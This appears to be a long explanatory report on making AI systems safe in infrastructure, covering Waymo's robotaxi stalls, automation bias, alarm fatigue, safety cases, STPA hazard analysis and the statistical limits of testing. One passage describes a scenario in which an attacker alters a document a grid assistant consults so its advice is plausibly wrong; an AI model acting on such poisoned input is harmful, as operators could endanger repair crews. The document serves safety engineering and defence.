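Marking the region shortens the queue by removing the human check. This is sensible if the cars judge dark intersections well. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they do, although remote assistants may have confirmed some of them. Removing the check also means that an error in marking a region would affect every car there.

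Officials had trouble getting basic facts. At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). It published the number of stops three weeks later. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that it asked seven companies how often remote staff help their cars, and that all seven refused to answer. Markey then asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

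California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, adopted rules in April that require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Companies must also direct their cars out of a declared emergency zone within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They must report cars that get stuck and give first responders a way to override a car. The emergency provisions apply from 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

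Three days later, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks, and Waymo cars again got stuck in gridlocked streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the manual overrides reportedly "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). City officials said in CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* that tow trucks took hours to reach the stalled cars because the trucks were stuck in the same congestion.

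In November 2026 the trigger was rain. Waymo paused its San Francisco service at about 11 a.m. on 18 November after cars had stopped on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The next time it acted earlier. With another storm forecast, it paused at 4 a.m. on 23 November, as Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports. (The DMV's ban on Waymo cars on freeways that month had a different cause, their repeated entry into construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.)

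An early pause is probably the most reliable of these measures, since parked cars don't need remote assistants. But it works only as long as people can do without the service, so a water plant can't use it. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping the cars away can't be a permanent answer either, because hospital technicians, for example, still have to get to work.

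The city has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, also want additional permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size.

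### Automation bias

Extra staff help little if they approve whatever the machine suggests. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

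| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. If an AI system errs in 1 case in 100 and its reviewers perform like that group, about 1 final result in 180 is still wrong. With reviewers like the inexperienced group, it is about 1 in 125. In terms of the beta-factor model, the person is a second channel whose errors overlap heavily with the AI system's.

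The experiment was small and used a single kind of input. Its error rate was also high, at 12 wrong suggestions out of 40, and it isn't obvious whether that makes the experiment overstate or understate the problem. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so radiologists who rarely see one might trust the system even more.

People can also miss a problem because an automated system doesn't flag it. This is closer to the situation in a control room, where operators watch many readings and rely on alerts. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that flagged events requiring a response. When the aid missed an event, the students who used it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid, although both groups could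 see the gauges. The participants were not trained operators, but the result weakens the case for counting a person watching a screen as a safeguard.

### Loss of skill

A person who takes over from an AI system has to do the task without it, often after months of relying on it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of lost skill in doctors. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the live video of the bowel. The study measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer.

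In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI, or 22.4%. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

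This doesn't prove the tool made the doctors worse. The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the adjustment didn't capture.

Another reason for caution is that doctors who used the AI tool in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%. A loss of skill might explain part of that drop too, but a tool built to find polyps ought to have offset some of the loss. A change in patients or workload therefore seems likely to have contributed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of examinations. The doctors might still have had the skill but paid less attention because they had grown used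 to the tool's markings.

Some flying skills seem to last longer than others with little practice. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without the map display and recognising failed instruments. If the same holds in a water plant, an operator will remember how to change the dose by hand but may struggle to work out what the dose should be.

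### Alarms that are nearly always false

Operators who supervise an AI system often depend on its alarms. If faults are rare, most alarms are false even when the detector is very good. Let p be the share of cases with a fault, d the probability that the detector catches a fault, and f the probability that it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. The probability that an alarm is real is

P(fault | alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

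Suppose one case in 10,000 has a fault, and the detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases. Among 10,000 cases it will raise about one real alarm and 100 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms are real. If the water plant's detector checks the dose every minute, 10,000 cases take about a week, and the operators get about 14 false alarms a day and one real alarm a week.

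An operator who dismisses every alarm is therefore right 99% of the time. A natural result is alarm fatigue, the tendency to respond slowly or not at all after many false alarms. Telling staff to be more vigilant does nothing about the cause. Catching 100% of faults instead of 99% would barely change the share of alarms that are real, but cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.01% of normal cases would raise it to about half.

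*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports that bedside monitors in five intensive care units produced more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days, including about 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms the researchers checked, 89% were false. These monitors were conventional devices, not multimodal AI, but any system that produces this many false alarms puts the same load on the people monitoring it.

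A plant might try to filter out false alarms by requiring two AI models to agree. If each has the error rates above and their errors are independent, about half of the alarms they agree on are real. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, close to what Bugaud measured for errors between families of vision-language models, only about 2% are real. Readings from a different kind of instrument are more likely to help.

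### When human oversight works

People and AI can do better together than people alone. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 80,033 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read most mammograms and two read those with the highest risk scores. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The AI group had a similar rate of false alarms and required 44% fewer readings.

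The radiologists read mammograms every day, and they had the original images, time to examine them and the power to overrule the system. But the trial measured the combined result of radiologists and AI, so it doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's errors. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is a reason to think they would miss many. An operator who counts on people to correct a model needs evidence of how often they catch its errors.

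A person can prevent harm only if the entire response fits into the time available:

time to notice + time waiting for help + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

Suppose an overdose at the water plant reaches customers 30 minutes after it begins. An operator who takes 5 minutes to notice it, 5 to decide what to do and 2 to close a valve can stop it in time. If the operator first has to wait 26 minutes for a specialist, the response takes 38 minutes and comes too late. In the Iberian blackout, large disconnections were about a second apart by the end. People cannot respond within a second, so the fallback has to be automatic at that speed.

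The person also needs information that doesn't come from the model, and a habit of checking it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be the ones who had checked its advice least. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more thoroughly, though still not completely. This was a small laboratory study, but its task is closer to plant operation than reading mammograms is.

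A human answer can also be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had all assured Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. At a plant, the controller's fixed dose range should therefore apply to doses a person enters as well as those from the model.

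In San Francisco, the people who knew what was wrong often lacked the authority to fix it. When the fire crew got stuck on Grant Avenue, the city had already sent Waymo two messages to keep its cars out of the area. Twenty-one minutes after the first message, a dispatcher was still on hold. The new two-minute rule gives local officials more power in such cases. Someone inside the company should also have the authority to stop the entire service without first proving that it is failing. On the night of the blackout, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service.

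Regular practice without the AI may not be enough to preserve skill. After the centres in the Polish study introduced the tool, they used it only on some days, and the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it. If the drop in detection was a loss of skill, working unaided nearly half the time did not prevent it. Drills should therefore measure how well people perform without the AI, not just record that they took part.

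Keeping spare staff is the most expensive condition to meet. If each request takes one minute to answer, 50 requests a minute require 50 people on duty, and somewhat more to handle random peaks. For Waymo, that would mean assigning most of its 70 remote assistants worldwide to one city. It is cheaper to reduce the number of machines that send requests at the same time, as Waymo has tried to do, and to keep enough staff for the requests that remain. A company can find out how many staff it needs by running a drill in which every car in a district sends a request at once.

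## What evidence is needed before deployment

A staffing drill answers only one of the many questions a company has to settle before it relies on an AI system. The company also has to explain why the answers together make the system acceptably safe, which engineers usually do in a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and offshore oil, the railways and high-rise housing followed after their own disasters, according to Habli and colleagues. Before safety cases, a company mostly had to show that it had followed the regulator's rules. With a safety case, it has to work out for itself what could go wrong and argue that it has dealt with those risks. This suits new technology, for which good detailed rules rarely exist yet.

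Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the assurance of a traditional system such as an autopilot into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system should do in it, look for hazards, write safety requirements, check that the requirements cover the hazards, specify how the system works, verify that the finished system meets the requirements, and argue that this is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby report that accidents of modern aircraft came from requirements that had missed something, and none came from a failure of verification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. A long test programme therefore does little good if engineers have not identified the right hazards to test for.

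### A control-room assistant and its operating envelope

In this hypothetical example, a regional grid company wants to install a control-room assistant like the one Thapa and colleagues imagine, but multimodal, so that it also reads network diagrams and live measurements.

The safety case begins with the intended use. When a line disconnects unexpectedly, the assistant recommends the next switching step to a qualified operator, who decides whether to carry it out. The assistant has no connection to the breakers. The company also lists excluded uses, such as restarting the grid after a blackout.

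The next requirement is an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which the company has shown that the assistant works and allows it to run. The company might require that measurements are less than 30 seconds old, that the diagrams match the current grid, that no more than two lines have unplanned outages, and that the operator has at least three minutes to decide. Software can check most of these conditions without examining the model. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nuclear plants do something similar, using a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity to check that the reactor is within safe limits, without detailed sensing of the core.

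Habli and colleagues also require an argument for conditions outside the operating envelope, because a real system will eventually leave it. Here the argument could be that the assistant stops displaying output and the operators return to their written procedures. That argument needs its own evidence, since operators may be out of practice with those procedures.

### Finding hazards with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding hazards in the commands and information that pass between people and machines. Unlike many older methods, which start from a part that breaks, STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Bad advice from an AI system often causes accidents of this kind.

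The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries, power cuts and damaged equipment. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that can lead to a loss. One hazard for the grid company is a live line with a repair crew working on it. Another is a grid so strained that one more failure would overload it.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who sends commands to whom and what information comes back. The assistant sends recommendations to the operator, the operator sends commands to the breakers, and measurements return to both the assistant and the operator. Repair crews phone the operator. The diagram already shows a gap, because the assistant doesn't receive those calls.

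The analysts then go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA uses four patterns:

| Pattern | Example for the grid assistant |
|---|---|
| Someone gives the command when it causes a hazard | It recommends switching on a line while a crew is repairing it |
| Nobody gives the command when the system needs it | It recommends nothing while a line heats up beyond its limit |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It recommends disconnecting one line before connecting its replacement, which cuts off a town |
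| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | It keeps showing a recommendation after the grid has changed |

Finally, they work out how each of these could happen. The assistant might recommend switching on the line under repair because the crew's permit is on paper, because the diagram is a version behind, or because it gives an old log entry more weight than a live reading, as can happen when a model combines text with other inputs. The operator might then agree because the recommendation looks like a normal procedure. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker has altered a document that the assistant looks up, so the advice is plausible but deliberately wrong.

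STPA can't show that the list of hazards is complete, because the list depends on what the analysts think of. Bloomfield and Rushby call writing good safety requirements extremely difficult and consider hazard analysis even harder. Habli and colleagues therefore want the safety case to include a separate argument for trusting the list, covering who took part, what they examined and how they will update it. The grid company would find it hard to defend a list written without a repair crew present.

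Each hazard should lead to a testable requirement. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that uses a neural network to spot wildfires. One hazard was that the emergency services would miss a fire, so the engineers required the alert service to locate each fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. Another hazard was a false alarm that sends firefighters to the wrong place. The engineers set the limit at the average for an existing alert service, which was 52 false alarms a month. This is sensible if the existing rate is tolerable, but otherwise it preserves a bad standard.

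### Claims, evidence and doubts

Once the grid company has identified the hazards, it can write its claims. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend attaching "defeaters" to them, which are reasons why a claim might be false. Before the case is finished, the company has to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. It keeps the refuted ones in the file so that a reviewer with the same worry can see how the company dealt with it.

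| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator never sees a recommendation to switch on a line under repair | Tests of a simple program that checks every recommendation against the list of work permits | A crew may start work before anyone enters the permit |
| After each recommended step, the grid could survive one more failure | A power-flow calculation that runs before the recommendation appears | The calculation may use an outdated model of the grid |
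| Operators reject at least 95% of wrong recommendations | Simulator sessions with deliberately wrong recommendations | Operators may look harder in a test than on a night shift |
| Operators manage safely when the assistant goes blank | Timed drills without the assistant | Skills may fade after a year of use |

None of these claims is about the model's accuracy, and two of them depend mainly on ordinary software. The company still needs to know how often the model is wrong, because a model that needs correcting every hour will wear out its operators. But the doubts show what to work on over the next month. For the top row, a crew could phone in before starting work, and the dispatcher could block the line in the permit list during the call.

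Evidence also has to separate a safe system from an unsafe one. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much a result adds to an assessor's belief, and whether it would support the opposite claim just as well. In terms of probability,

odds after the test = odds before × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | unsafe)

Suppose an assessor thinks an assistant is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If a safe assistant is 95% likely to pass the vendor's benchmark and an unsafe one is 80% likely to, a pass raises the assessor's belief that the assistant is safe only from 50% to 54%. If a safe assistant is also 95% likely to pass a test on storm days, but an unsafe one is only 10% likely to, a pass on that test raises the belief from 50% to 90%. The assessor can only guess at these probabilities, but even with rough guesses, the assessor can identify a test that nearly every assistant would pass.

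Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from the conclusion someone wants to draw. A test might show that the assistant made no dangerous recommendation in 5,000 past incidents. Concluding that it will make none next winter requires a reason to think next winter's incidents will resemble the old ones. By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, assessors should accept a case only when they cannot think of any new information that would change their minds. An AI system in a changing grid will rarely meet this standard in full, so the case has to list the risks that remain.

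### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues offer a template for such a case, called the BIG argument, which stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Balanced means that the case covers trade-offs between safety and other values, such as privacy and fairness. Integrated means that anyone can trace a technical test back to the harm it should prevent. Grounded means that the case builds on established safety practice, such as hazard analysis.

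The template has four linked parts. The ethics argument covers who benefits and who bears the risk. If the assistant tends to recommend cutting off the same rural district whenever power is short, the company has to justify that, even if the total number of power cuts falls. The system argument covers the assistant, the checking program, the operators and the control room together. The third part covers a model trained for one purpose, including its training data and tests. The fourth covers a general-purpose model, whose developer doesn't know where customers will use it. A company that adapts a general-purpose model needs both the third and fourth parts.

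The York group's example from intensive care shows how to trace a harm to a technical choice. Researchers trained a model to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to patients with sepsis. Sudden changes in dose can be dangerous, and the model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. The researchers then gave the model information about the previous dose and added a training penalty for changes above a fixed size, which reduced the share to 8%. Ordinary accuracy testing might not have revealed the problem, because nobody would have counted sudden changes without first identifying them as a hazard. The revised model's share was still well above the clinicians' 3%, and matching clinicians more closely on old records doesn't prove that patients would do better.

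The supplier's tests of a general-purpose model can't replace the system argument. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with aviation, where the US regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software alone, because the same program can be harmless in one aircraft and dangerous in another. A supplier might show that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, which is useful but doesn't show whether the model can tell two neighbouring breakers apart on a diagram.

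The BIG argument doesn't specify how safe a grid assistant must be or how much evidence is enough. Its users must set those numbers, which are the hardest to determine. It also calls for case studies on actual AI systems. Its main value is that it makes missing evidence easy to see, so a reviewer will notice if a company has extensive evidence about the model and none about the operators.

### Five assurance criteria

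Thapa and colleagues start instead from the constraints under which operators work, and derive five criteria for judging whether a security measure will help them. The criteria work as questions to ask about a safety case, but Thapa and colleagues stress that they are not a complete compliance framework.

*Detection-to-containment latency* is the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone confirms it is contained. Researchers usually report a detector's speed or accuracy instead. Suppose the grid company's detector flags a bad recommendation in two seconds, but the operator needs a minute to understand the alert, the shift manager takes four minutes to approve a response, and carrying it out and checking it takes three more. The latency is about eight minutes, and a detector twice as fast would reduce it by one second.

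*Explainability and interpretability* concern whether an explanation helps the operator decide whether to trust, escalate or override a recommendation, or fall back on the old procedure. An operator on a night shift would probably find it useful to see the date of the diagram the model used, the limit the action would breach and the available alternative, but a coloured map of which words influenced the model is unlikely to help.

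*Adversarial robustness* means safety against attackers who adapt and combine methods. A typical laboratory test changes one input at a time. Thapa and colleagues want evidence that the system stays safe when several problems occur at once, such as an altered manual during a storm while half the measurements are late.

*Supply-chain risk mitigation* covers where every component came from and how quickly the company can go back to an earlier version. Test evidence also has to identify the version it applies to. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes storing each test result with a hash of the exact model tested and the test conditions. If the supplier replaces the model, the hash no longer matches, and software can block the new version until somebody repeats the tests. This protects against accidentally using old evidence, but it doesn't improve weak tests.

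*Incident response* means that the company can isolate the model, preserve its inputs and outputs, continue operations manually and reach the supplier. The company can provide evidence of this before deployment by rehearsing each step, including calling the supplier's emergency number.

### What each stage of testing can miss

Companies usually test in stages, each closer to real operation than the last. Early stages are cheap and safe, so it makes sense to find as many faults there as possible. Each stage misses some kinds of faults, and some of these go undetected in every later stage.

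Engineers can test the assistant on recorded data by replaying past incidents and comparing its recommendations with what an expert panel considers right. They can run thousands of cases in a day and damage the inputs on purpose. Habli and colleagues describe tests in which researchers gradually added haze, blur or contrast changes to images. Every model got worse, but at different rates, and with enough haze a different model performed best. A company that picks its model on clean images may therefore pick the wrong one for hazy winter conditions. Replays can't show what would have happened if the operator had followed a different recommendation, because the records contain only the consequences of what people did. The records also leave out every emergency the region hasn't had yet, and the model may have been trained on old incident reports.

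Engineers can test an AI assistant on a simulated grid, where its recommendations take effect and they can watch the results. They can also create blackouts on demand. But a simulation contains only what its builders knew. In the Iberian blackout, some generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. A simulator whose builders assumed that generators followed the rules would have made the grid look more stable than it was, and an assistant that passed thousands of tests on it would have been unprepared for those disconnections.

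In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect real relays, controllers and operator screens to a real-time simulation of the grid. This finds faults that software-only tests miss, such as a measurement that arrives four seconds late, a unit converted twice, or a warning too long for the screen. But a laboratory usually has only a few devices in good condition, while the grid has thousands, some decades old with settings nobody has checked for years.

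In silent running, the assistant works beside the existing system and receives live data from the control room, but nobody sees its recommendations. Engineers later compare them with the operators' decisions. This is the earliest stage with the real inputs, including broken sensors and missing permits. When the assistant and the operator disagree, an expert may need hours to decide which was right, and sometimes nobody can. Silent running also provides no evidence on automation bias, since operators can't rely too much on advice they never see. Rare events accumulate slowly too. A control room with 20 relevant incidents a month would see only 120 in half a year.

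In a *limited release*, one control room uses the assistant on day shifts, with an extra operator present. This is the first stage at which the company can observe how operators react to the advice. Operators may behave more carefully while someone watches, and habits such as accepting advice unread may take longer to form than the trial lasts. A small release also can't reveal problems that arise only at a larger scale. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests when its fleet was small, and the San Francisco blackout affected many cars at once, a condition that ordinary driving had not tested.

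*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns against relying too heavily on such tests. It argues that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that surviving the test flights is only part of the evidence. The grid company has more influence over the permit check and the three-minute rule than over the model, so early design decisions may improve safety more than another month of silent running.

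### How much testing can prove

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random with a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, the test must be long enough that a system with that rate would get through it without a failure only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system runs for n hours without failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. The following table gives the failure-free test time needed to show each required rate.

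| Rate to rule out | Hours without failure | With one unit | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per hour | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 per hour | 3,000,000 | 342 years | 125 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 per hour | 3,000,000,000 | 342,000 years | 342 years |

If a single failure occurs during the test, the required test time rises from three million hours to about 4.7 million. The hours count only for the version tested, so a supplier that replaces its model every three months would never complete the 125 days.

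The last column holds only if the units fail independently. Suppose a region has a serious emergency, such as a blackout or an ice storm, once every five years on average. The chance that 125 days contain no emergency is about 93%. In that case, a thousand units in the region would collect three million hours of evidence, none of it about emergencies. If an emergency occurs, all thousand units go through the same one, so their records are closer to a single observation than to a thousand.

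For an assistant that acts only on request, the rule applies to requests. After 120 incidents of silent running without a dangerous recommendation, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be as high as 2.5% per incident. Lowering that upper limit to one in a thousand would take 3,000 incidents without a dangerous recommendation, or 12.5 years at 20 incidents a month.

Safety engineers have known for decades that testing can take too long to demonstrate very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. At that rate, a single unit would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Even with 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would take an average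 of 114 years. They also considered whether engineers could find and fix faults, watch the failure rate fall and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six fixes. If this trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli's calculations make testing look more feasible for systems that receive inputs less often. The aircraft software receives ten inputs a second. If a system received one input a day and engineers could test each in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take about 16 months. A grid assistant that answers a few requests a day is closer to this case, so millions of simulated requests could provide far more evidence than years in the control room. But someone has to establish the right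 answer to each request, as Butler and Finelli note, and the simulated requests have to resemble real ones.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an assessor may reasonably believe after a successful test. If the assessor knows only that a system has run for n hours without failure, it has about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failure. To believe that it will run for a billion hours without failure, the assessor therefore needs close to a billion hours of testing, or strong grounds for that belief before testing begins.

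Those starting grounds are the basis of the main reply, which is that earlier evidence can reduce the burden. Suppose the engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that a component has no dangerous faults at all. The remaining 10% is the chance that it fails at least once in a million hours. After n hours without failure, the probability that it is faulty is at most

0.1e^(−λn) / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−λn))

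This drops below 5% after about 750,000 hours, a quarter of the original three million. The reduction depends on having grounds for the 90% figure. Engineers can read every line of a short program that checks a list of permits and perhaps prove it correct, but no such grounds exist at present for a neural network with billions of parameters.

It therefore makes sense to make the most demanding claims about the simplest component. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way to calculate the benefit. Suppose the assistant makes a dangerous recommendation at most once in 1,000 requests, and the engineers are 99% confident that the permit check is free of faults. A dangerous recommendation gets through only if the assistant errs and the check is faulty, so the probability is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. This limit holds even if both fail on the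 same requests, because the calculation uses the chance that the check has any fault. It also assumes that the permit list is right, because even a faultless check will let a dangerous recommendation pass if a crew has started work without a permit.

Aviation's safety record transfers poorly to multimodal models. Strigini (2025) observes that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe although nobody has tested airliners' software for a million years. But that record rests partly on software whose workings engineers understand in detail, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that such understanding is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. Strigini also recalls that Bev Littlewood asked in the 1980s how a requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion flights had become a fact in Airbus's sales talk. Strigini advises writing the probabilistic argument out in full, which often shows that the original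 claim was outlandish but that a more modest one could hold if someone collected the missing evidence.

### Ability and reliability

A model that can do hard tasks may still fail often at easy ones. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model's success rate drops to a given level. Its 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only about one hour at 80%. METR puts the newer Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more at 50%, which is about the longest its tasks can measure.

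Even an 80% success rate is far too low for infrastructure. METR's method fits a curve in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If the curve for Opus 4.6 held at higher success rates, the task length at 99% would be about 11 seconds. That number is only an illustration, because it extends the curve well beyond METR's data, and the tasks are mostly software work and include none from control rooms. Still, each increase in required reliability probably rules out a large part of the model's apparent ability. A grid company that sees the assistant solve a difficult fault in a demonstration therefore learns little about how often it gets easy ones wrong.

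### A large trial of an image-only system

MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial that found more cancers with AI support, is an example of strong evidence. Between 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer are missed, since some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. So the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next (Gommers et al., The Lancet, 2026). The AI group had 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women (1.55 per 1,000), and the comparison group had 93 among 52,872 (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers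 had decided beforehand to accept an upper limit of 1.20, so the AI group did no worse by their standard, but the result doesn't establish that it did better. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both.

The trial compared screening with AI to the existing practice, on ordinary patients and with a limit fixed in advance. Few AI systems in any sector have evidence as good. But the trial covers only one AI product, one brand of scanner and four screening sites in one region of Sweden. The system read only images, so the trial provides no evidence on models that combine scans with notes or blood results. It also didn't test a new version of the software or a network outage, or measure the radiologists' skills after ten years. By the rule of three, a harm that never occurred among 53,043 women could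 still occur as often as once in about 18,000.

A grid company can't easily copy this design because grid emergencies are rare and each one affects every control room in the region, whereas mammograms are numerous and one woman's result doesn't affect another's. The company could instead randomly assign operators in a simulator to work with or without the assistant, give them the same emergencies and set the acceptable limit in advance. This would be weaker evidence than MASAI, but far better than a vendor's benchmark.

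### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety covers equipment that must work to prevent an accident, such as a relay that disconnects an overloaded line. The main international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SIL) for the functions this equipment performs. A function in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for SIL 1, and fewer than one per 100 million hours for SIL 4. One failure per million hours, a rate that would take 342 years to demonstrate with a single unit, is only the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

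*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but acknowledges elsewhere that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. For the highest levels, the standard relies instead on a disciplined process: clear specifications, reviews, static analysis and code that people can understand. A neural network has no readable specification to check it against. The 2010 edition mentions AI mainly as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against it at every level above SIL 1.

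ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, deals with AI directly and sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I with existing functional-safety standards. For Class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and have methods to achieve them. For Class III, no such methods are available. A large vision-language model probably belongs in Class III. The report also distinguishes between AI used inside a safety function, AI that can affect one indirectly, and AI with no influence on safety. The grid assistant would fall in the second group, because it never operates a relay but can lead an operator to strain the grid.

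A technical report contains guidance but no requirements, so a company can't claim to comply with it. The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of use. For the grid company, the simplest approach is to keep AI out of the safety function. The permit check and the protection relays can meet the existing standards, and the company then has to show in its safety case that the assistant can't weaken them. Meeting a standard is separate from any legal conformity check, which depends on the sector and the country.

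### Confirmation bias in safety cases

The people who write a safety case argue that a system is safe, and they usually want it to go into service. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) as the primary hazards of assurance. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that work on the aircraft's safety case had become largely a paper exercise, carried out by people who already assumed the aircraft was safe.

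Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede another of the critics' points, that there is little solid evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Companies adopt them because the idea seems sound. Comparing an industry's accident rates before and after it introduced safety cases wouldn't show whether they work, because a disaster usually prompted their introduction and much else changed at the same time.

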